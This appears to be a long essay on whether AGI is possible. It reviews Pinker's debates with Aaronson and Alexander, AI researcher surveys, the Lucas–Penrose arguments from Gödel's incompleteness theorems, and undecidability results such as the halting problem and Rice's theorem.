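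In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker finds most definitions of AGI either circular ("smarter than humans in every way") or mystical, as if intelligence were a power to solve any problem. He instead defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". For example, whether a basketball move is clever may depend on whether the player wants to win or lose, and the move may work under professional rules but not college rules. Pinker infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so he expects no AGI, "just better and better gadgets". He also asks why anyone should care whether the best automatic driver would make a good babysitter.

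Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, so he offered the example of a computer that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If the computational theory of mind is true, such a machine is possible in principle, if only by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson did not expect anyone to build AGI that way. He wanted to show that people could recognize at least one thing as superintelligence, and that whether it can be built is therefore an engineering question.

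Pinker gave three replies:

- Brilliance is not an all-purpose power. "In many areas Einstein was no Einstein," he wrote, citing Einstein's views on quantum physics and his call for a world government.
- The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a constant increase in speed helps as little as it does with the scheduling problem.
- Science needs experiments, and particle accelerators and clinical trials run at their own pace.

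Aaronson answered the point about search by noting that a simulated Einstein, before being sped up, would already have Einstein's gift for shortcuts. That seems right, and it leaves the point about experiments as the strongest of the three. As Pinker says, speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. This limits what a superintelligence could achieve, but it doesn't prevent a machine from matching a human scientist, who has to wait for the same experiments.

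The charge that AGI is circular or mystical is also weaker than it was in 2022. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, which is neither circular nor mystical. Pinker's premise that every intelligence serves particular goals in particular environments is true of people as well. Since one person can still learn to drive, look after a baby and translate a letter, the premise can't rule out a machine that does all three.

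### Superman and the general-purpose computer

Aaronson and Pinker continued the argument a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which Aaronson introduces with a question from the blogger Sarah Constantin. Pinker defends *g*, a statistical measure of general intelligence reflecting the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Constantin saw an apparent inconsistency and asked why general intelligence could not extend well beyond the human maximum. Pinker replies that *g* describes differences between people, not how thinking works. He compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could use it to design a "supervehicle".

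He then compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and so on, and would recognize it if they met Superman. That doesn't mean a single advanced physiology could supply all these powers, or that athletes could gain them by taking more steroids. People do build flying machines and X-ray machines, but each relies on its own technology.

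Aaronson replied that Pinker was conflating two questions. He called an idea coherent if people could recognize an instance of it, and physically realizable if the laws of nature allow one. A perpetual motion machine is coherent but not realizable, while a square circle is not coherent. Aaronson argued that if Pinker now accepted that people would recognize a superintelligence, he had to explain why physics should forbid one. Aaronson saw no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit, since the width of the birth canal, the need to move and a limited energy supply all restricted their size.

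The comparison with Superman assumes that different abilities need different devices. Aaronson's counterexample is the general-purpose computer, which can play music, store books, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult sums. A sceptic in the 19th century might have seen no reason to expect all this from one machine. The tasks have no more in common than flight and X-ray vision, but a computer can do them all because each can take the form of operations on symbols. The example shows that a varied list of abilities is no sign that a single machine cannot have them, though it doesn't prove that human abilities share a mechanism in the same way.

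Pinker later agreed that it is "notoriously foolish" to say what a technology will never do, citing controlled fission and moon landings. But he thought it just as foolish to extrapolate from imagination and ignore costs and benefits. His example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s but will almost certainly never see, because it would be very hard to build and of doubtful use. This argument is much better than the one from 2008, and more modest, since it makes the prospects of AGI depend on difficulty and demand.

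### Driving as a test case

Pinker also used driving as an example, which people can now check. Driving has a simple goal, fairly straightforward inputs and only three dimensions of control, and companies had huge incentives to automate it. He admitted he would have expected machines to surpass human drivers years earlier. In 2022 that still looked "years if not decades away", and he asked his readers to multiply the difficulty by all the other things people can do.

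Aaronson thought the best self-driving prototypes were already nearly as safe as human drivers, at least for a taxi service in a single well-mapped city. He expected regulation and public fear to hold them back even after they became safer than people.

By late 2026 the record was mixed. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published in Fortune in November, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week. The company found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But on November 11 California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide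 for the second time that year.

Measured by injuries, self-driving cars became safer than human drivers within about four years in the places where they operate, which is nearer to Aaronson's estimate than to "decades". Pinker was right that a task that seems simple can include many awkward cases, such as a police car blocking the road, which almost any human driver would know how to handle. The ban doesn't quite fit Aaronson's prediction of irrational resistance either, because the regulators were responding to real mistakes.

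The example is also weaker evidence about AGI than Pinker hoped. AGI would indeed be a very long way off if engineers had to solve every human task separately, as they did with driving, but they would not have to if a system could learn many skills from one course of training.

### Pinker's later statements

Language models are the obvious candidates for such a system, and Pinker underestimated them. In his first exchange with Aaronson, he doubted that larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would avoid its silly blunders. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles, except to show how well it could fake them.

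The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who took the other side in 2022, reviewed these forecasts in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He recalls that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 could, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander accuses him of deciding at each stage that progress was about to stop. That is a little harsh, because Pinker's answer in 2022 was "Perhaps, though I doubt it", but he did doubt further progress each time.

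Pinker has conceded part of this. In Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025), he says the models can do more than he would have guessed from the way they are built, and that his intuitions "may be useless" for systems with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. He still thinks the models work differently from a brain, because they need the equivalent of 30,000 years of speech, while a child is talking within two years. As with Chomsky's impossible languages, the difference matters to psychologists but doesn't limit what the models can do. Someone who can't trust his intuitions about these systems also has little basis for saying they will never reach human-level intelligence.

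Pinker's writing in 2026 is mostly about catastrophe. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity, and in September 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and repeated that most such scenarios are "preposterous". Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) noted that 2027 was six weeks away. Alexander and his co-authors had called it the most likely year when they published the scenario, though Pinker also reported that their median dates were somewhat later. Even if the scenario fails completely, that will count against only one forecast of superintelligence and its effects, and AGI could still arrive more slowly.

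Pinker's argument about AGI, which Alexander quotes from the September letter, is that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He notes that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each. This is some evidence against expecting a separate gadget for each problem. Marcus would attribute part of this performance to conventional software that companies have attached to the models, such as code interpreters. If he is right, Pinker has a point that mechanisms matter, but the resulting system is no less general.

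The 2008 argument still has defenders in a slightly different form. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that "we have no idea how to create" superintelligent machines, that nobody knows whether they are possible, and that they are many key innovations away. But if we don't know how to create them or whether they are possible, we can't confidently estimate how far away they are, just as Rutherford couldn't have done for a reactor when he had no idea how to build one.

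### Long chains and alternative routes

Pinker also objects that imagined futures pile up assumptions. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic supports this objection. If a scenario needs four steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only a 41% chance. The singularity is such a scenario, since it needs a machine of superhuman intelligence, then one that can improve on itself, then a long series of further improvements without a bottleneck.

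Each detail added to a story about the future makes it less likely, but the bare claim that AGI will arrive is different, because any one of several routes would be enough. Researchers might get there with larger networks, with networks joined to older rule-based methods (as Marcus recommends), by copying a brain, or in some way nobody has thought of. If four independent routes each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 59%. Real routes are not independent, because the same obstacle could block several of them, so the true figure would be lower, though still higher than for any single route.

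### Trends, mechanisms and track records

If an imagined future is not evidence that AGI is coming, a trend might be. Suppose that steady improvement over several generations of models is three times as likely if AGI will arrive within a few decades as it is otherwise. Observing that improvement would raise the odds of AGI arriving in that time from 1:4 to 3:4, or the probability from 20% to 43%. The ratio of three is invented, but a trend counts as evidence for AGI only if the ratio is above one.

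Trends can mislead when people extend them too far. In *Singular Simplicity*, from the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, Nordmann (2008) rejects any attempt to derive the singularity from exponential growth. Marcus likes the joke about a father whose baby doubled his weight in a month and who therefore expected him to weigh a trillion pounds by college. The mistake is obvious because we know how children grow. Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason to place the limit just below human ability. This is a fair answer to anyone who is sure of such a limit, but it gives no date for AGI and doesn't rule out a limit there.

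Knowing how something works is better evidence than being able to imagine it. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by a critic of AI alarm, describes how physicists at Los Alamos in 1945 had to ask whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it would not, and they trusted the answer because they understood the nuclear reactions involved fairly well. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for intelligence. But the same talk lists the existence of thinking minds as the first premise of the argument it attacks. Those minds are a precedent in nature, which domed cities never had, and the precedent should count for a good deal with someone like Pinker, who thinks the brain is a physical information processor.

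Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that some people with impressive forecasting records take imminent superintelligence seriously. He also separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change, and forecasters can be right about one and wrong about the others. Their records are a reason to consider their views, but they mostly built those records on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record on the arrival of AGI. Pinker distrusts such numerical estimates. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the dispute by Robbins (2026), the fictional Pinker calls Alexander's odds of human extinction "moods with decimal points". But Pinker's "never, ever" is also an estimate, of zero, and he has no better record to support it.

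### What AI researchers expect

Surveys combine forecasts from many people. The researcher Katja Grace and her colleagues have repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. In late 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they asked 2,778 researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

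The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for this reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecasts also change quickly. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence at 2060, 13 years later than this survey did.

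In 2024, 1,580 researchers answered a further survey. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, more than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Most were academics without a company affiliation, so commercial interest doesn't obviously explain their answers. But they had chosen to work on AI, and people who expect a field to make little progress tend not to join it.

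These forecasts shift by decades with the phrasing of the question, so they are no basis for planning around a particular year. They are also much weaker evidence than the Los Alamos kind, because they record what researchers believe without supplying a mechanism. But both definitions of the goal set a higher bar than AGI, since machines must beat human workers on cost as well as quality. When asked about tasks, the people closest to the work gave even odds of machines reaching that bar within about 25 years.

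## Lucas and Penrose: the argument from Gödel's theorem

Unlike Chomsky and Pinker, John Lucas and Roger Penrose claim to have proved that a computer can never equal the human mind. They start from two theorems about formal proof that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Logicians accept the theorems, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, there is a wide consensus that arguments using them to show the mind's superiority fail.

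### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Both must be exact enough for an algorithm to check whether a given list of formulas is a proof. The standard system for arithmetic is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, counting, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system of arithmetic proves even false statements such as 1 + 1 = 3.

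Let F be any consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Gödel's theorems, with a later improvement by J. Barkley Rosser, are as follows:

- First theorem: there is a statement in the language of F that F can neither prove nor disprove.
- Second theorem: F cannot prove that F is consistent.

Gödel's theorems don't apply to some weaker systems. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication can prove or disprove every statement in its own language, and so can a standard version of Euclidean geometry. The theorems also concern only what a particular system can prove, so Gödel did not find a truth that nobody could ever prove. If F can't prove a statement, some other system can, if only because someone can add the statement to F as an axiom.

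### How to build the unprovable sentence

Gödel's method produces a specific sentence for each system. It has three stages.

1. Turn formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. The formula "0 = 0" is then the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these as powers of the first three primes packs them into a single number, 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way.
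2. Turn proof-checking into arithmetic. Whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is now a matter of calculation, and F can do the calculation. "F proves formula *y*" becomes "there is a number that codes a proof of formula *y*".
3. Make a sentence about its own number. Take this formula with a blank: "Filling the blank in formula number ___ with that formula's own number gives a sentence that F does not prove." Suppose its code number is 5,000 (a real one would be enormous). Write 5,000 in the blank and call the resulting sentence G. G is about the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula 5,000 with 5,000, and that sentence is G.

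G is therefore true exactly when F does not prove G. Logicians call it the Gödel sentence of F. People often paraphrase it as "this sentence is not provable in F", although strictly it is a statement about whole numbers.

Suppose F proved G. Some number would code the proof, and F could prove this by calculation, so F would also prove that G is provable. But that is equivalent to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true, because G is true exactly when F does not prove it.

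This reasoning is elementary enough to formalize in F. F cannot prove G, but it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". The second theorem follows, because if F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G in one more step. Most of the dispute about minds concerns the condition that F is consistent.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the first theorem shows mechanism to be false, meaning that minds cannot be explained as machines. His argument goes like this:

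1. Suppose some machine is a complete model of a person's mind.
2. The machine has a finite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. Written out on paper, these are the rules and axioms of a formal system F, and the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of F.
3. F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
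5. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
6. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

An engineer might respond by adding G to the machine's axioms. Lucas answers that this makes a different machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. Repeatedly adding Gödel sentences according to a rule doesn't help either, because the enlarged system still has a finite description and therefore a Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

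Turing had considered such arguments in the late 1940s and rejected them. In his 1950 paper, which Lucas quotes, he remarked that a person who outdoes a machine in this way has beaten only that one machine, and that there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines". Lucas replies that he is asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior, so a single difference is enough, however trivial.

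The reply is fair, but it makes the argument much less relevant to AGI. Lucas accepts that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect. A machine that could not assert its own Gödel sentence might still do everything that Hendrycks and colleagues require of a well-educated adult. Lucas also allows that a sufficiently complicated device might have a mind of its own, although he would then no longer call it a machine. This exception can't cover a program on a digital computer, because a Turing machine could run any such program, however complicated.

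The argument also concerns an idealised mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* reports a 1983 objection by D. Boyer that everything a person produces in a lifetime is finite, so a machine could be programmed to reproduce it. Lucas answered that what matters is everything a living person could do, not just what they actually do. That answers Boyer, whose machine would only replay what a person had already produced. But AGI has to match people with limited lives and memories, and nobody has shown that such people can do anything in mathematics that a computer can't.

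### Knowing that a system is consistent

The best-known objection to Lucas concerns step 5, where the person sees that G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if F is consistent, then G". F can prove that too, so the person has no advantage over the machine unless they know that F is consistent.

Mathematicians do know that some systems are consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot justify. But Lucas has to be able to establish consistency for whatever system the mechanist proposes, and experts can be wrong even about systems they designed. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to a system of his own. Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser later proved that Church's system was inconsistent.

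Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, illustrates the difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain mechanical test. If some number failed the test, Peano arithmetic could confirm the failure by calculation. Adding the hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom therefore gives a consistent system if the hypothesis is true and an inconsistent one if it is false. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody could see whether the system's Gödel sentence was true.

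People learned the answer in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An AI produced the proof, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. So in this case people got from a machine the knowledge that Lucas's argument needs.

A defender could say that an ideal mind would eventually have settled the hypothesis. Koellner replies that the argument would then need a mind that can tell whether any given formal system is consistent. No Turing machine can do that, so assuming that a mind can do it amounts to assuming the conclusion.

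Lucas had two answers to the problem of consistency. He argued that the second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, and that a mind can step outside the system and use informal arguments. But those arguments rest on assumptions that might themselves be inconsistent, and it is not clear how a person could step outside their own mind the way they can step outside Peano arithmetic. Lucas also argued that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if we do, the assumption could be false. A machine could also assume its own consistency without being able to prove it.

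People, like machines, seem unable to assert some true sentences consistently. In 1962 C. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Nobody would conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers, and a machine's inability to assert its own Gödel sentence is not obviously a more serious limitation.

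### Machines that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems. Turing's more important reply was that it therefore places no limit on a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. People make mistakes too, so a machine could match them without being infallible. In conversation with Lucas, Putnam similarly suggested that human beings may be inconsistent machines.

Lucas replies that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argues that people drop a contradiction when they notice it and that sane people don't believe everything, whereas an inconsistent system proves everything. He considers a machine with a rule for suppressing contradictions, such as rejecting whichever of two conflicting results has the longer proof. He dismisses such a rule as arbitrary because the machine would use a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another. He maintains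 that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

The reply that an inconsistent machine would believe everything works only against a machine that draws every consequence of its beliefs. Real reasoners draw very few. Mathematicians worked with an inconsistent notion of sets before anyone noticed the contradiction, and they did not use it to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. Large language models sometimes contradict themselves without asserting every sentence they can form.

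Lucas's claim about self-correcting machines also has a gap. To apply Gödel's theorem, he must say which of the machine's statements make up F. If F contains every statement the machine ever makes, it includes the mistakes and may be inconsistent, and then the theorem doesn't apply. If F contains only the statements the machine never takes back, there may be no algorithm that can list them, since the machine could always withdraw a statement later. F would then not be a formal system in Gödel's sense. Logicians can still construct a similar sentence for such a machine, but Putnam's problem returns, because to know that the sentence was true, a person would have to know that all the statements the machine never takes back were correct.

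### A program that nobody can identify

Writing down a machine's Gödel sentence requires a full description of the machine. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that we may be Turing machines without being able to find out which ones. If the program of the human mind is too complex for us to understand, we can't construct its Gödel sentence, let alone see that the sentence is true. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might help construct the sentence, but somebody would still have to establish that the system was consistent.

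Gödel had reached a conclusion similar to Lucas's, but weaker, in a 1951 lecture that remained unpublished until 1995. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that it can never solve. The problems he had in mind concern whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

Suppose that the ideal human mind can prove exactly the statements that some machine can produce, and that all of them are true. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true statement the machine cannot produce. It cannot produce the statement's negation either, because the negation is false. The mind can therefore neither prove nor disprove the statement. So if the mind is a machine, some problems are absolutely unsolvable for it.

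Gödel called this alternative "a mathematically established fact", and he allowed that both halves might be true. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was the philosophical one that human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. He recognised that his theorems are also consistent with the view that the mind is a machine and cannot answer some questions. Someone who expects AGI can accept that view, since the machine would then have the same limits as the mind it matched.

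Koellner shows that this is as far as the theorems go on assumptions that are very generous to Lucas. The ideal mind in his framework knows every truth of elementary logic, including many that have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It draws every consequence of what it knows, it never errs, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it does. The logician William Reinhardt and later Timothy Carlson worked out what follows from these assumptions:

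- Gödel's alternative is provable.
- It is consistent to suppose that the ideal mind is a Turing machine.
- It is even consistent to suppose that the mind knows it is a Turing machine.
- It is inconsistent to suppose that there is a particular Turing machine that the mind knows itself to be.

Someone can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which one. Similarly, Lucas's reasoning shows at most that we could not know of any particular machine that we are that machine. Koellner suspects that the argument has seemed convincing because people confuse this conclusion with the claim that we are not machines. His framework may not include every assumption Lucas would accept, but it includes all those that Lucas and Penrose have stated for their earlier arguments.

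### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the debate in 1989 with *The Emperor's New Mind*. His argument was much like Lucas's, except that it used Turing's closely related result about the halting problem. He later summed up its conclusion by saying that mathematicians are not using "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. A sound algorithm is one that leads only to truths. Koellner agrees that the conclusion follows, but it leaves open the possibility that mathematicians may be using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

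In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose offered a new argument that was meant to close this gap. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a clear summary of it, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything a certain mathematician can establish.
2. She knows that her own reasoning is sound. So if she is F, then F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption that she is F. On the supposition in step 1, F′ is sound too, so she can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
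4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But she reached it using only her own reasoning, which is F, and the assumption that she is F. Together these make up F′, so F′ can prove it.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

This argument is cleverer than the earlier one. The mathematician infers the program's soundness from her trust in herself, so she doesn't have to check a vast program for consistency. She only supposes that her own program is F and derives a contradiction, so she doesn't have to discover which program it is either.

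The argument then depends on whether she can know that her own reasoning is sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, his review of the book, Chalmers is willing to grant that people are fundamentally sound. He thinks a defender of AI should say that a sound system captures our reasoning but cannot demonstrate its own soundness. If so, step 2 fails, because the mathematician cannot establish that her reasoning is sound.

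Chalmers also argues that believing in one's own soundness is enough to produce a contradiction. In a simple version, the mathematician considers the sentence "I can never establish this sentence." If she could establish it, it would be false, and her reasoning would be unsound. She believes her reasoning is sound, so she concludes that she can never establish the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, so she has established it. The contradiction arises without assuming that she is a machine, so a contradiction of this sort can't show that she isn't one.

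Logicians can block such paradoxes by restricting how sentences refer to truth and provability, and Penrose's argument might work under suitable restrictions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested this with a system called DTK, which he considers a natural choice, and found the argument invalid in it. Gödel's alternative is provable in DTK, but neither half of it can be proved or refuted there, even under stronger assumptions about provability. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He also constructed a theory in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound argument against mechanism, but he considers that argument implausible.

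The logician Solomon Feferman also reviewed the book, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*. He praised its "gems of exposition" but found technical mistakes in its treatment of the first theorem. Penrose replied to these criticisms in 1996.

Other critics doubt that mathematicians are sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 and that nobody found the error in it until 1890. Penrose answers that such slips are correctable, and that his argument concerns only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true. McDermott finds this too vague. The distinction does seem hard to apply, because many competent mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof for 11 years. If a result is unassailable only if nobody will ever find a mistake in it, mathematicians can't be certain which of their results qualify, and they can't use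 this standard to certify their own soundness.

### Physics that no computer could simulate

Penrose also concludes that the brain must contain some process that no computer can simulate, since the brain is a physical object and, by his argument, people can do mathematics that no computer can. He looks for this process in a future theory of physics, because a computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, if only very slowly. *The ascendancy of man*, a 1990s profile of Penrose in Times Higher Education, reports his belief that a new physics will be crucial to any description of consciousness. He suggests that the relevant quantum processes take place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

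Penrose has not abandoned the idea. In a conversation recorded in 2024 and posted in November 2026 as FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he explains why he believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. He also discusses how it might be connected to the collapse of the wave function, in which a quantum system with several possible outcomes ends up with one.

Most scientists regard quantum mechanics as irrelevant to how the brain works, according to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some of the reasons. Stanley Klein argued in 1995 that quantum effects would be hard to find in the activity leading up to a nerve cell's firing, because the brain is too warm and its proteins are too floppy. Penrose accepts that the firing itself is a classical process. He proposes that microtubules alter the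 strength of connections between nerve cells, but Klein objects that he never identifies a change that would require quantum physics.

These objections show that Penrose's proposal lacks support, but they don't show that it is impossible. Chalmers and McDermott both observed that its main support was the argument from Gödel's theorem. Penrose also appeals to Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of conscious decisions. Chalmers adds that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness than why computation should.

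If Penrose is right about the brain, a digital computer could not achieve human-level AI, and that is how every leading AI company is trying to build it. Engineers might still eventually build it with a device that uses the same physics as the brain.

### Proofs found by computers

By late 2026 AI systems had proved several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, and computers had checked some of the AI-written proofs line by line. These proofs do not affect the formal argument. A proof that a computer can check is a derivation in some formal system, and Gödel's theorem implies only that such a system cannot prove some truths, so it may still prove any number of difficult results. Lucas expected as much in 1961, when he wrote that machines could in many respects produce truths of arithmetic "far better than human beings can".

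The proofs do count against the broader claim that people discover deep mathematics through a kind of insight that no computation could supply. That claim gives the argument much of its appeal. Penrose presented his 1994 argument as a case against modelling "mathematical understanding" on a computer. If finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had required a non-computable process in the brain, a program running on ordinary chips should not have found one. Mathematicians may still use such a process, but evidently it isn't necessary for work of this difficulty.

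A defender could answer that the programs borrow human insight, since they learned from mathematics that people wrote. This answer has some merit, and De Toffoli and Duede report a heated dispute about how much credit for the AI proof of the Navier–Stokes problem belongs to human mathematicians. But human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors, and the special insight was supposed to be needed for the step from the existing literature to a new proof.

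De Toffoli and Duede object on different grounds, arguing that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. By this definition, the machines have not proved the Riemann hypothesis. The objection resembles Chomsky's complaint about programs that succeed without explaining anything, and it may give mathematicians a good reason to want better proofs. But it concerns what people get out of a proof, so it doesn't address Penrose's claim about what it takes to find one.

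The AI proofs are weaker evidence about the choice of new axioms. Gödel noted that mathematicians can settle a statement that one system leaves open by moving to a stronger system, for example from arithmetic to set theory. A program can add axioms by rule, but somebody has to judge whether the stronger system is trustworthy. If people have a non-computable ability, it would matter most in making this judgment. But people judge fallibly, since the first form of set theory was inconsistent, and a machine would only need to judge about as well as they do.

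## Undecidable problems and uncomputable ideals

Lucas and Penrose started from what a formal system cannot prove. Other arguments start from problems that no program can solve, or from definitions of perfect reasoning that no program can follow. Such problems and definitions certainly exist, but whether they rule out AGI depends on whether people can do better than programs and whether ordinary intelligence ever requires doing so.

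### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. To solve the halting problem, a single program would have to determine which of these will happen for every program and every input. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, sketches the classic proof that no such program exists. A slightly fuller version goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always gives the right verdict: "stops" or "runs forever".
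2. Write a new program D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the verdict is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H's verdict on this run is "stops", D loops forever. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

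A faster computer would not help, because the contradiction arises however quickly H runs. But the proof shows only that no single method works for all programs. As Zhang points out, some individual cases can still be solved. For example, a program whose only instruction is "print hello" will clearly stop.

Other short programs are much harder. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, list it among the famous open questions of mathematics. A program can search for a counterexample in three steps:

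1. Start with the number 4.
2. Try every pair of primes smaller than the number. If no pair adds up to it, stop.
3. Otherwise, add 2 to the number and go back to step 2.

The program gets past 4 (2 + 2), 6 (3 + 3), 8 (3 + 5) and 10 (3 + 7), and it stops only if the conjecture is false. A person who could always tell whether a program halts could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture by looking at these three lines. Nobody could do that when Dean and Naibo wrote. From 1859 until November 2026, nobody could say whether a similar search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would ever stop, either.

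The halting problem rules out AGI only if people are free of the limit it places on computers, and there is no sign that they are. The limit would also have to matter to intelligence, but nobody calls mathematicians unintelligent because they have been stuck on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Checking programs and finding the shortest one

Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to almost everything else people might want to know about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

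No program can always tell whether another program sorts lists correctly. Suppose such a checker existed. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that first runs P and then sorts whatever list it was given. The new program sorts lists correctly exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

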